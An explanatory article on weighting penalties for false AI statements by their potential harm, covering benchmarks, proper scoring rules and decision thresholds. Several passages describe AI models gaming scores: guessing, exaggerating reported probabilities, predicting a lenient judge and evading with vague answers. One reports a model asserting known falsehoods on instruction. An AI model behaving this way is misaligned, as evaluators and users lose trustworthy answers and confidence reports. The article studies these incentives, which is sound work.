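# Weighting penalties for false AI statements by the harm they could do

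## What it means to penalise false statements by their stakes

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage one word at a time. It produces false statements as fluently as true ones, and researchers call a plausible, confident falsehood a hallucination. Hallucinations differ greatly in how much harm they can do. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an invented expansion of an acronym with an invented capacity limit for an elevator.

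The acronym example comes from a real test in November 2025, when the team, most of it at OpenAI, asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, but believing them would probably not harm anyone. A building manager who believed an invented load limit for an elevator could overload it and injure people.

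The stakes of a statement are the harm it would cause in a given setting if it were false and someone acted on it. Penalising false statements by their stakes means giving a model a larger penalty, during training or testing, for errors that could do more harm. The usual method is a severity weight, a number that multiplies the penalty for an error.

### How models are scored now

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. Most schemes mark each answer right or wrong and report accuracy, the share of right answers. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. An admission of ignorance may still earn only 3 or 4 points because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual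 errors may earn 5 or 6.

Under right-or-wrong marking, a wrong answer and a refusal both earn nothing, so a guess can only help the score. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything, getting 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

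Some tests subtract points for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions built by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and a refusal earns 0. The average, multiplied by 100, gives an index from −100 to 100. Applying the same arithmetic to the SimpleQA results gives o4-mini about −56 and GPT-5-mini about −5, which reverses their order. Oddly, a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Scores have risen a good deal since, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first, at 54.

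Laboratories use net scores too. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, gives more right and more wrong answers, and has slightly lower net accuracy.

All of these penalties are flat. The AA-Omniscience questions cover health, law, software engineering, the humanities and other fields, and an error in any of them loses one point. A benchmark that included both the acronym and the elevator question would deduct the same amount for an error on either.

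A few rules come closer to grading by consequence. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a composite index of nine tests, several of them graded pass or fail. One test, in which models automate office software, gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a guardrail, a condition that was true at the start and had to remain true. A separate legal test, outside the index, gives no credit for work that contains a "material" hallucination. Each rule separates errors that void the work from errors that don't, and penalises all the errors that void the work equally.

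### Losses, scoring rules and calibration

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce a quantity called a loss or increase one called a reward. A penalty adds to the loss or subtracts from the reward. Evaluation scores apply to the finished model, but they also influence development, because developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by their effect on the scores.

Many arguments about penalties concern models that report probabilities. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a reported probability and the outcome into a score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the subject to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. His rule sets the penalty as the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens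 and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70 percent chance of rain. If she reports 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 1 raises it to 0.30, and hedging at 0.5 raises it to 0.25. No report does better than 0.7. A scoring rule is proper when reporting the probability one believes gives the best expected score, and strictly proper when every other report does worse.

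Rules that look just as reasonable can fail this test. If the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, rather than its square, an honest report of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.42. A report of 1 receives only 0.30, so the forecaster does best by feigning certainty.

Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, sets the penalty as the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, applies this penalty to every next word in the training text. The penalty doesn't depend on what the word is about or what a mistake would lead to. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, treats proper rules as both a measure of performance and a training signal. Accuracy is a weaker measure. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative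 Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) points out that it is not strictly proper, since it depends only on which answer the model picked. A model that is 51 percent sure of the right answer gets the same score as one that is 99 percent sure.

Waghmare and Ziegel note that multiplying a whole scoring rule by one positive number does not change which report is best. Severity weights differ from error to error, so this result does not automatically apply to them.

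A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80 percent of the claims it makes with 80 percent confidence are true. The statistician Philip Dawid used the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about a fraction *t* of the days for which she forecast a probability *t* of rain. Calibration is a weak requirement. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model is perfectly calibrated if it invents every answer and attaches zero confidence to each. Many users would prefer that such a model not answer.

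Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". A model's coverage is the share of questions it answers.

### When answering pays

Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose *L* points, and an abstention earn 0. *L* is the error penalty. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect *p* points from the chance of success and a loss of *L*(1 − *p*) from the chance of failure. Answering beats abstaining when

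*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 0, which rearranges to *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, *t*. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Anyone who wants a particular threshold can run the formula backwards and set *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the 2026 paper, print a penalty of 2 beside the threshold of 0.75. The correct figure is 3; a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two-thirds.)

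With no penalty, as in plain accuracy scoring, the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess. The required penalty rises quickly as the threshold approaches 1, from 99 at a threshold of 0.99 to 999 at 0.999.

Examiners have long penalised students' wrong answers in the same way, for example in India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. They can get the same effect without negative marks by giving partial credit for a blank. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a blank 0.75, a student should answer only when she is more than 75 percent sure. The threshold is the same when a wrong answer loses 3 marks and a blank earns 0.

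Under a flat penalty of 1, a model does best to answer both the acronym question and the elevator question whenever it is more than half sure. If the elevator question has a severity weight of 9 and the acronym question keeps a weight of 1, the model should still guess at the acronym when it is 51 percent sure, but it should state a capacity limit only when it is more than 90 percent sure.

So far silence has been free, and often it is not. Someone who asks whether chest pain calls for an ambulance, and gets no answer, may lose time that matters. Let an abstention therefore cost *a* points. Answering now has to beat −*a* instead of 0:

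*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > −*a*, which rearranges to *p* > (*L* − *a*)/(1 + *L*).

| Error penalty *L* | Threshold if abstaining is free | Threshold if abstaining costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

When a blank is penalised as much as an error, the threshold falls to zero and the model should always answer. The formula also covers credit for a blank, which is a negative penalty. With *L* = 0 and *a* = −0.75, the threshold is again 0.75.

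Both formulas assume that *p* is accurate. If an overconfident model assigns 95 percent confidence to answers that are right 60 percent of the time, it will clear a threshold of 0.9 and lose an average of 3 points per question. A higher penalty increases the loss from this mistake, and the model can't avoid it until its confidence estimates become more accurate.

### Stakes are not the same as falsity

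A statement's degree of falsity is how far it departs from the truth, regardless of the harm it could do, so the most false statements aren't always the most harmful. "Perfect Guard Group Buy" has no truth in it but could do almost no harm. Giving an elevator's limit as 1,100 kilograms when it is really 1,000 overstates it by only a tenth, but someone may load the elevator to that figure.

Marking schemes that go beyond right and wrong often measure how false an answer is. AA-Omniscience has a "partially correct" class, which neither earns nor loses a point. Its example is an answer of "25" when the reference figure for the heating value of coal coke is 24.8. Answers are put in this class because they are close to the reference, so a slightly wrong weight limit for an elevator could also qualify.

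A severity scale can measure how false a statement is without measuring how much harm it could do. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) objects that a benchmark that counts errors treats a wrong date and a fabricated court ruling alike, and proposes a severity scale from 0 to 4. A wrong middle name rates 1, a wrong year for a major event rates 2, and a large, confident fabrication, such as an invented statute or a book that does not exist, rates 4. Some of the intermediate levels depend on whether a reader who acted on the answer would be misled, but none depends on what would then happen to the reader. An invented acronym would probably rate near the top, and an elevator limit that is off by a tenth well below it. The scale is a sensible way to measure how far a model's answers depart from the facts, but using it to weight penalties would penalise the acronym more, even though the wrong elevator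 limit could do more harm.

### What a weight can depend on

An evaluator can assign a severity weight to a question and its setting before the model replies, say 9 for load limits in a building-maintenance tool and 1 for acronyms. The setting must be included because the wording of a question rarely determines its stakes. A student revising for an engineering exam and a technician about to load a lift may type the same sentence. Kalai and colleagues make a similar comparison, ranking an overestimate on a capacity sign as more serious than a small error in helping someone study.

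Weights can also depend on the outcome. For example, a model might report the probability that a patient's symptoms signal an emergency. A report that is too low may keep the patient at home during a real emergency, while one that is too high leads to a wasted trip when there is no emergency. An evaluator might multiply the penalty by 9 in cases that prove to be emergencies and by 1 in the others. The cost ratio, which is how heavily one kind of error counts relative to the opposite kind, is then 9. The evaluator may give the model this scheme in advance, but the model reports before the outcome shows which weight applies.

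A third possibility is to weight the statement the model makes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes such a score for medical advice. The score adds up the weights of risky wording in each reply, such as directions about treatment or cues of urgency. The researchers set these weights by hand according to how much harm each phrase might do. An adjustment keeps replies from scoring high merely because they are long. The score does not check whether the advice is correct, so an instruction to go to hospital at once counts as risky wording whether or not it is sound.

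A scheme can weight penalties by the question, the facts, the model's statement, or a mix of these. For example, if overstating an elevator's limit is penalised more than understating it, the weight depends on both the model's figure and the true one. The distinction still matters because it determines how much the model can influence its own penalty. The model chooses its words but not the question or the facts, so when the weight depends on the statement, the model can lower its penalty by saying something milder than it believes.

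It is therefore still unclear whether a scheme can grade errors by their stakes and keep honest reporting as the model's best policy, or whether it would let a model score well by, for example, refusing every dangerous question. Somebody also has to decide how large each penalty should be. Kalai and colleagues called penalties matched to real harms ideal but impractical, since they would vary with the problem, the application and the users. Candidates for setting the penalties include the developer, the business that deploys the model, a regulator, the person asking and the model itself. The model already makes judgements of this sort. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 follows, more often than recent Claude models, instructions to assert things it knows to be false when it judges that the falsehood would do little harm.

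## Mathematical results: which weightings keep honest reporting optimal

Honest reporting remains optimal when the severity weight is set by the question. If the weight depends on the outcome, the model can score better by exaggerating, unless the evaluator also changes the scoring rule. A weight based on the model's own statement does not distort the probabilities it reports, but it changes which claims the model has an incentive to make. Most of the proofs come from research on weather and economic forecasting, where rare disasters pose the same problem.

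### Weights set by the question

Take a proper scoring rule that gives a penalty *S*(*q*, *Y*) to a forecaster who reports the probability *q* when the outcome is *Y*. Let *p* be the probability she believes, and let E be the average she expects given that belief. Because the rule is proper, E[*S*(*p*, *Y*)] ≤ E[*S*(*q*, *Y*)] for every other report *q*. Multiplying both sides by a positive weight *w* gives *w* E[*S*(*p*, *Y*)] ≤ *w* E[*S*(*q*, *Y*)].

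E[*S*(*p*, *Y*)] ≤ E[*S*(*q*, *Y*)]

E[*wS*(*p*, *Y*)] = *w*E[*S*(*p*, *Y*)] ≤ *w*E[*S*(*q*, *Y*)] = E[*wS*(*q*, *Y*)]

If an evaluator gives the elevator question a weight of 9 and the acronym question a weight of 1, the model still minimizes its expected penalty by reporting what it believes on both.

In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) prove a version of this for agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps. At each step the agent reports the probability that it will eventually succeed. The evaluator may want to give early steps more weight, since a misjudgement there can affect everything that follows. The weighted total is strictly proper as long as the evaluator fixes the weights independently of the agent and keeps them all positive.

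The proof moves *w* outside the average, which is valid only if the weight carries no information about the outcome beyond what the model already has. This condition can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose doctors assign severity weights to patients' messages after reading what happened to each patient, and give high weights to messages from people who had heart attacks. Each weight is attached to a message, but it depends on the outcome. To avoid this, the doctors should see only the information the model is given.

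The proof also covers a weight that multiplies the whole score. If the evaluator multiplies the points for right answers, errors and abstentions all by 9, the confidence threshold doesn't change. Multiplying only the penalty for an error raises the threshold, as it did for the elevator question. Honest reporting remains optimal in both cases, because the model still does best by comparing its true confidence with the threshold. An evaluator who wants a model to be more cautious about dangerous questions should therefore weight only the error penalty. Weighting the whole score instead trains the model more strongly to answer those questions correctly.

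### Weights set by the outcome

A proper scoring rule stops being proper when an evaluator multiplies it by a weight that varies with the outcome, such as one that increases the penalty for a bad forecast when disaster strikes. In 2007 Amisano and Giacomini proposed multiplying the logarithmic score by an outcome-dependent weight. *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) showed that a forecaster could exploit their score.

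To see why, let *g*(*y*) be the true probability density of the outcome *y*. The expected weighted penalty for a forecast *F* is the integral of *w*(*y*)*S*(*F*, *y*)*g*(*y*). Apart from a constant, this is the ordinary expected penalty in an imaginary world where outcomes follow *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A proper rule rewards the forecaster for describing that world instead of the real one. Her best report is

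*f*(*y*) = *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*) / ∫ *w*(*z*)*g*(*z*) d*z*.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.1, and the evaluator multiplies a squared-error penalty by 10 if the event happens and by 1 if it does not. A forecaster who reports *r* can expect a penalty of

0.1 × 10 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.9 × 1 × *r*² = (1 − *r*)² + 0.9*r*².

The expected penalty is smallest when *r* = 1/1.9, or about 0.53. It is 0.47 for this exaggerated report, compared with 0.82 for the honest report of 0.1. Switching to the logarithmic score would not help, because the best report is the same for every strictly proper rule.

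In general, the forecaster does best to report the odds it believes multiplied by the ratio of the weights. With a ratio of 10, odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 9. In the earlier medical example, the weights were 9 and 1, so a model that saw a 10 percent chance of an emergency would do best to report 50 percent. Working back to the original 10 percent requires knowing the weights, which a patient reading the report would not know.

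Such a weight can easily enter a score by accident, as it does in the agent scores of Raghu and colleagues. Their theorem requires fixed weights, but their experiments calculate the weights from the total number of steps in each run. The first step gets a weight of 0.4 in a run of four steps and 0.2 in a run of nine. If successful runs take four steps and failures take nine, an agent with a 50 percent chance of success gets its best expected score on the first step by reporting 67 percent.

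Judging forecasters only on disasters is an extreme form of weighting by outcome, with a weight of 1 when disaster strikes and 0 otherwise. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that always predicting calamity then becomes a worthwhile strategy. It mentions the Italian seismologists tried for not warning the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court found six scientists guilty of manslaughter in 2012, and the Supreme Court in Rome acquitted them three years later.

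The team simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and unpredictable noise. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part, and an "unconditional" one always gave the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", knew the predictable part but added 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes to it.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5 percent of outcomes |
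|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest outcomes. This problem disappears when outcomes are easy to predict, because the perfect forecaster can then predict the large ones.

Lerch and colleagues found a similar reversal in real forecasts of American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that did best over the whole period looked poor when they counted only the tenth or so of quarters with very low growth or very high inflation. In the high-inflation quarters, all four models they compared also appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes little sense.

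A test for language models can have the same flaw. If the test contains only messages from patients who turned out to need an ambulance, a model that calls an ambulance for everyone gets a perfect score.

Training on an outcome weight produces the same exaggeration. In *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct the wind forecasts of Britain's Met Office at 124 weather stations. In one experiment, they counted errors fully when the observed wind was in the top tenth and progressively less for weaker winds. On days that turned out very windy, the weighted model's forecasts were 26 percent better than those of a model trained without weights. Over all days, its predictions of whether the wind would be that strong were 18 percent worse, because it predicted strong winds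 far too often.

### Repairing an outcome-weighted score

For a quantity such as wind speed, a forecaster can state *F*(*z*), the probability that the speed will be at most *z*, for every level *z*. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) calculates Brier's squared error at each level and adds up the results. Gneiting and Ranjan's version, the threshold-weighted CRPS, puts a weight inside the sum:

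twCRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*.

Here *y* is the observed speed, and 1{*y* ≤ *z*} equals 1 if *y* is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. In effect, the forecaster answers a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the wind speed will be at most 60 kilometres an hour, at most 61, and so on. The evaluator gives more weight to the questions about high winds. Because each weight depends on the level *z* in the question and not on the observed speed *y*, the two-line proof applies and the score stays proper.

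A forecaster who predicts a gale on a calm day is now penalized. When Lerch and colleagues put all the weight on levels in the top 5 percent, the perfect forecaster received a penalty of 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022) explain in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* that an evaluator can get the same result by raising every value below the threshold to the threshold, in both forecast and outcome, and then using the ordinary CRPS. The difference between a calm day and a breezy one then has no effect on the score, but the probability of a gale still does.

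Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, keep the outcome weight but alter the forecast before scoring it. The evaluator distorts the forecast just as the weight would have encouraged the forecaster to do, then calculates the weighted penalty. In the example with weights of 10 and 1, the forecaster reports 0.1 and the evaluator converts it to 0.53. She gets the lower expected penalty of 0.47 without exaggerating. If she reports 0.53, the evaluator converts it to 0.92 and her expected penalty rises to 0.76.

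When the weight is zero outside the disaster region, their method gives the same score to two forecasters who agree on how deep a flood would be if one came, even if one puts the chance of a flood at 1 percent and the other at 90 percent. Holzmann and Klar solve this by adding a second proper score for the probability that the outcome falls in that region.

The same method works for many other scoring rules. In *Properization*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) take a faulty rule and find, for each possible belief, the report with the best expected score. They then score the forecaster as if she had made the best report for the belief she states. Stating her true belief already gets her the best report, so she cannot improve her expected score by lying.

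The repaired rule may not be very informative. For example, the plain-distance penalty rewards feigned certainty, and the repair fixes this by rounding every report to 0 or 1 before scoring it. The result is the ordinary error rate, which is proper but has the same weakness as accuracy.

Some scoring rules cannot be repaired by converting each forecast to the report with the lowest expected penalty, because no such report exists. One rule that Brehmer and Gneiting discuss divides the squared error by the variance the forecaster claims. Claiming a larger variance always lowers the penalty, so no report is best unless the evaluator caps the variance.

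### Schervish's theorem: severity as a choice of thresholds

An evaluator can also penalize a miss more than a false alarm without multiplying anything by the outcome. For example, an inspector might order a review whenever the reported probability of a fault exceeds a threshold *c*. Under the scheme in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the penalty is *c* for a needless review, 1 − *c* for an unreviewed fault, and zero for a correct decision. At a threshold of 0.1, the penalty for missing a fault is nine times the penalty for a needless review.

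If the true probability of a fault is *p*, reviewing has an expected loss of *c*(1 − *p*) and skipping the review has an expected loss of (1 − *c*)*p*. Reviewing has the lower expected loss exactly when *p* is greater than *c*. An honest report therefore always leads to the decision with the lower expected loss, which makes this loss a proper score. It is not strictly proper, since reports of 0.2 and 0.9 both lead to a review when *c* is below 0.2.

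In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish proved that, under mild technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of these costs over different thresholds. Conversely, every such sum with non-negative weights is proper.

The Brier score gives every threshold an equal weight of 2, and *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) contains a short check. If the event does not happen, a report of *q* incurs the cost *c* at every threshold below *q*. If it does happen, the report incurs the cost 1 − *c* at every threshold above *q*. The totals are

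∫₀^*q* 2*c* d*c* = *q*² and ∫_*q*^1 2(1 − *c*) d*c* = (1 − *q*)²,

which are Brier's squared errors for the two outcomes.

The logarithmic score comes from the weight 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), and the same calculation gives penalties of −ln(1 − *q*) and −ln *q*. This weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01, so the logarithmic score puts far more emphasis on decisions where one kind of error does much more harm than the other. The emphasis is the same whether the more harmful error is a miss or a false alarm.

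To make misses count more, the evaluator shifts weight towards low thresholds. For example, the weight 6(1 − *c*) produces a penalty of 2(1 − *q*)³ if the event happens and 3*q*² − 2*q*³ if it does not. The penalty is now 2 for reporting 0 when the event happens and 1 for reporting 1 when it does not. Honest reporting still minimises the expected penalty. If the true probability is 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.171 for reporting 0.1, 0.178 for reporting 0.05 and 0.196 for reporting 0.2.

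The same method can penalize a complete miss nine times as heavily as a complete false alarm. With the weight 90(1 − *c*)⁸, the penalty when the event happens is 9(1 − *q*)¹⁰. This penalty is 9 for a report of 0, about 1 for a report of 0.2 and only 0.01 for a report of 0.5. Reports of 50 percent and 90 percent therefore get nearly the same score. This is fine for users who would act on a 10 percent risk, because they would act in both cases, but a user who acts only above 70 percent would learn little from the score.

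Both examples belong to a family of weights that Raghu and colleagues use in their agent scores to reflect that some errors are worse than others. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes asymmetric weights for models that predict patients' risks.

The answer-or-abstain scheme fits the theorem too. It puts all its weight on one threshold, *L*/(1 + *L*), so a severity weight on the error penalty moves that threshold without rewarding dishonesty. However, the scheme tests confidence only at that threshold. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that different proper scores often rank the same forecasts differently. An evaluator who picks one is therefore also deciding whose losses matter.

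### What proper weights do in training

Reporting the true probabilities optimizes a strictly proper score, whatever positive weights it uses. If a model could learn those probabilities exactly, the weights would make no difference. Real models don't learn them exactly, and the weights influence where their errors occur.

After their experiment with outcome weights, Wessel and colleagues trained the wind models on the threshold-weighted CRPS. Forecasts of winds in the top tenth improved by about 1.3 percent on average on that score, but forecasts of the whole range of winds got worse, by 3.64 percent in one version of the model. Training that version on the ordinary score plus 20 times the threshold-weighted score kept nearly all the improvement for strong winds and reduced the overall loss to 1.58 percent. Averaging the forecasts of the ordinary and weighted models also reduced the trade-off.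 The gains and losses were not large, and the gains depended on having enough data, since training on a single station brought little benefit.

These models had only a few adjustable numbers, so they might have been too rigid to fit both ordinary and extreme winds. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tried a range of models, including neural networks. With ordinary training, none gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds, not even the more flexible ones. Adding a penalty for miscalibration at the extremes improved calibration there but made the forecasts worse overall.

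Modest outcome weights can still be useful. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes HRRRCast, an American weather model. Its training multiplies squared errors for rain and storms by a factor that rises from 1 for common events to 3 for rare, intense ones. Because the factor depends on the intensity of the event, the theory predicts some exaggeration. But the team reports that the weighting improved forecasts of intense storms without harming forecasts of ordinary weather. Unweighted training had neglected rare storms, which a modest weight may partly correct. The team avoided weights that grow without limit because they can destabilise training or produce unrealistically strong storms.

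Rare disasters also make testing difficult. If a dangerous failure occurs once in 1,000 cases, a test of 100 cases will contain no failures about 90 percent of the time. In those tests, a model that puts the risk at zero will score better than one that gives the correct figure. In simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that when no outcome passed the threshold, the weighted score favoured whichever forecast gave disaster the lower probability.

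They also found that weighted scores were generally no better than unweighted ones at picking out the superior forecast. Holzmann and Klar reply that weighted scores serve a different purpose, which is to let an evaluator choose a forecaster who is right about disasters even if she is poor on ordinary days. That is a reasonable aim for stakes-based penalties, but it requires a test with enough dangerous cases.

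### Weights set by the model's own statement

Suppose someone asks how much of a medicine to take. The model can name a specific dose, which has a 0.9 probability of being right. Or it can say something vague, for instance that the dose depends on the patient's weight, which has a 0.99 probability of being right. The evaluator sets the error penalty at 20 for a dose and 1 for a vague remark, and any correct statement earns 1 point. The expected scores are

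specific dose: 0.9 − 20 × 0.1 = −1.1

vague remark: 0.99 − 1 × 0.01 = 0.98.

The model does best to make the vague remark. Even silence, at 0, beats giving the dose.

The remark would also score higher than the dose under a flat penalty of 1, by 0.98 to 0.80, because vague statements are easier to get right. The severity weight widens the gap. Under that weight, the dose must have a probability of about 0.952 to score better than silence and more than 0.999 to score better than the remark.

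The model can get the higher score while reporting honestly. If it attached a probability to its claim and the evaluator used squared error with the same weights, its best reports would be 0.9 for the dose and 0.99 for the remark. The expected penalties would be 1.8 and about 0.01, so it would still choose the remark. Propriety makes the honest probability optimal for a given claim, but it does not affect which claim the model makes.

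This shift is wise when the model really is unsure, a wrong dose could do serious harm, and the person can easily find the right one on the package or ask a pharmacist. A one-in-ten chance of a dangerous dose is too high a risk, so the best reply would admit the uncertainty and say where to look.

The shift to a vague remark is evasive when the model knows enough to help and the person needs the answer. At 99 percent confidence, stating the dose has an expected score of 0.79, well above silence, but the vague remark still scores higher. A parent with a feverish child at night might then guess the dose, and this scheme does not penalize the model's error of omission.

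One remedy is to give more credit for useful answers. If a correct dose earns 2 points instead of 1, the model should give the dose when it is 99 percent sure and make the vague remark when it is 90 percent sure. That seems about right, though someone has to decide how much more a correct dose is worth than the remark.

Another remedy is to attach the weight to the question. Any wrong answer to "What dose should I take?" would then lose 20 points, and a remark that does not answer the question would count as an abstention. The model would gain nothing by changing the subject. An evaluator could also deduct points for abstaining. If the deduction were 1 point, the model should name a dose whenever it was more than about 90 percent sure. The grader would have to judge whether a reply answers the question, which is harder when a model gives a range of doses or says that a dose "may" be suitable.

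### What the proofs cannot show about systems that write text

The proofs concern a forecaster who reports a number in answer to a question that someone else has chosen. A language model writing a page of medical advice chooses which questions to address, how precisely to answer them and whether to state its confidence. An evaluator can split the page into claims and weight each one, but the weights then depend on what the model chose to write, even if the evaluator applies a proper score to every claim.

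A proper score rewards predicting what the evaluator records, which may differ from the truth. Suppose a model judge accepts every true claim and 30 percent of false ones. A model that assigns a claim a 50 percent chance of being true then gets its best expected score by reporting 65 percent, the chance that the judge will accept the claim. Multiplying the score by a severity weight does not correct this.

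Missing outcomes cause a similar problem. Raghu and colleagues consider agents whose runs are cut off by a step limit. If the evaluator counts unfinished runs as failures, an agent scores best by reporting the probability that it will both finish and succeed. For example, if an agent would succeed 80 percent of the time without the limit, but a quarter of its runs are cut off regardless of how they are going, its best report is 60 percent. Medical advice has a comparable problem because an evaluator may never learn what happened to a patient the model told to stay home.

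The advice may also change the outcome. If a model's warning gets a patient treated in time, the emergency it predicted may never happen. But the proofs compare different reports about an event whose probability is the same whatever the forecaster says.

A proof can identify the policy with the best expected score, but training may not find it. The wind models fell short even though they reported explicit probabilities and their designers could check them against thousands of measurements. A language model may not have a single, stable probability for a claim, and its answer can vary with the wording of the question. Experiments are needed to determine whether heavier penalties make such a model more careful or just lead it to make fewer claims.

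## Decision theory: whether costs belong in training or in the decision

Severity weights include the harm an error could do in the score. Under the main rival approach, the developer trains a model only to give accurate probabilities, and whoever acts on a probability weighs the harm. For example, a student and a building manager who ask about the same elevator would both learn that there is a 90 percent chance that it can carry 1,000 kilograms. The student can write the figure down, but the manager should read the elevator's capacity plate, because an error could do more harm there.

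### Four costs, one threshold

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces the cost-based version of this idea to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied pattern-recognition systems that may refuse to classify an input. A wrong classification has one cost, and a refusal has a smaller one. Under Chow's rule, the system accepts its most probable answer only when that answer's probability passes a threshold determined by the costs. When refusing is free, the threshold is the familiar *L*/(1 + *L*).

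Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, treats the choice between two actions, such as raising an alarm or doing nothing. There are four possible results, each with its own cost, but only two differences between them affect the decision. Let *A* be how much worse a false alarm is than correctly doing nothing, and *B* how much worse a miss is than correctly raising the alarm. If the event has probability *p*, an alarm saves *B* with probability *p* and wastes *A* with probability 1 − *p*. Raising it is the better choice when

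*pB* > (1 − *p*)*A*, which rearranges to *p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*).

Elkan's example is a set of German loan data that came with a table of costs: 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the two correct decisions. With these costs, the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above one-sixth. Elkan objects that a refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the customer is, so the profit of 1 should be recorded as a gain on repaid loans, not as a cost of refusing. This change keeps the difference in cost between lending and refusing the same for both kinds of customer, so the threshold stays at one-sixth. It does change the totals, which matters when comparing scores from different sets of cases.

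Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2 percent of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15 percent, and a $10,000 payment when it is above about 2 percent. It can use the same fraud model for both, because the amount matters only when it decides whether to refuse. Those who would keep costs out of training would handle the acronym and elevator cases the same way.

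The amount of a payment is at least known in advance. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, Elkan (2001) announced work with Bianca Zadrozny on cases where the cost isn't known in advance and has to be estimated along with the probability.

The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple statistical models, tend to rank cases correctly but usually give probabilities that are too extreme, so Elkan recommends finding their threshold by experiment instead of taking it from the formula. Scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, now includes a tool that does this for given costs.

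### How reweighting imitates a moved threshold

Many learning algorithms output only a class, in effect using a probability threshold of 0.5. Elkan proved that multiplying the number of negative training examples by *t*/(1 − *t*) makes such an algorithm use a threshold of *t* instead. For a threshold of 0.1, the developer keeps one in nine of the negative examples or, equivalently, counts every positive example nine times.

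The method works because it multiplies the odds by nine, just as outcome weights of 9 and 1 do in a scoring rule, so a true risk of 10 percent again becomes 50 percent. Anyone whose true risk is above 10 percent ends up above 50 percent, so the algorithm makes the same decisions as one with a lower threshold.

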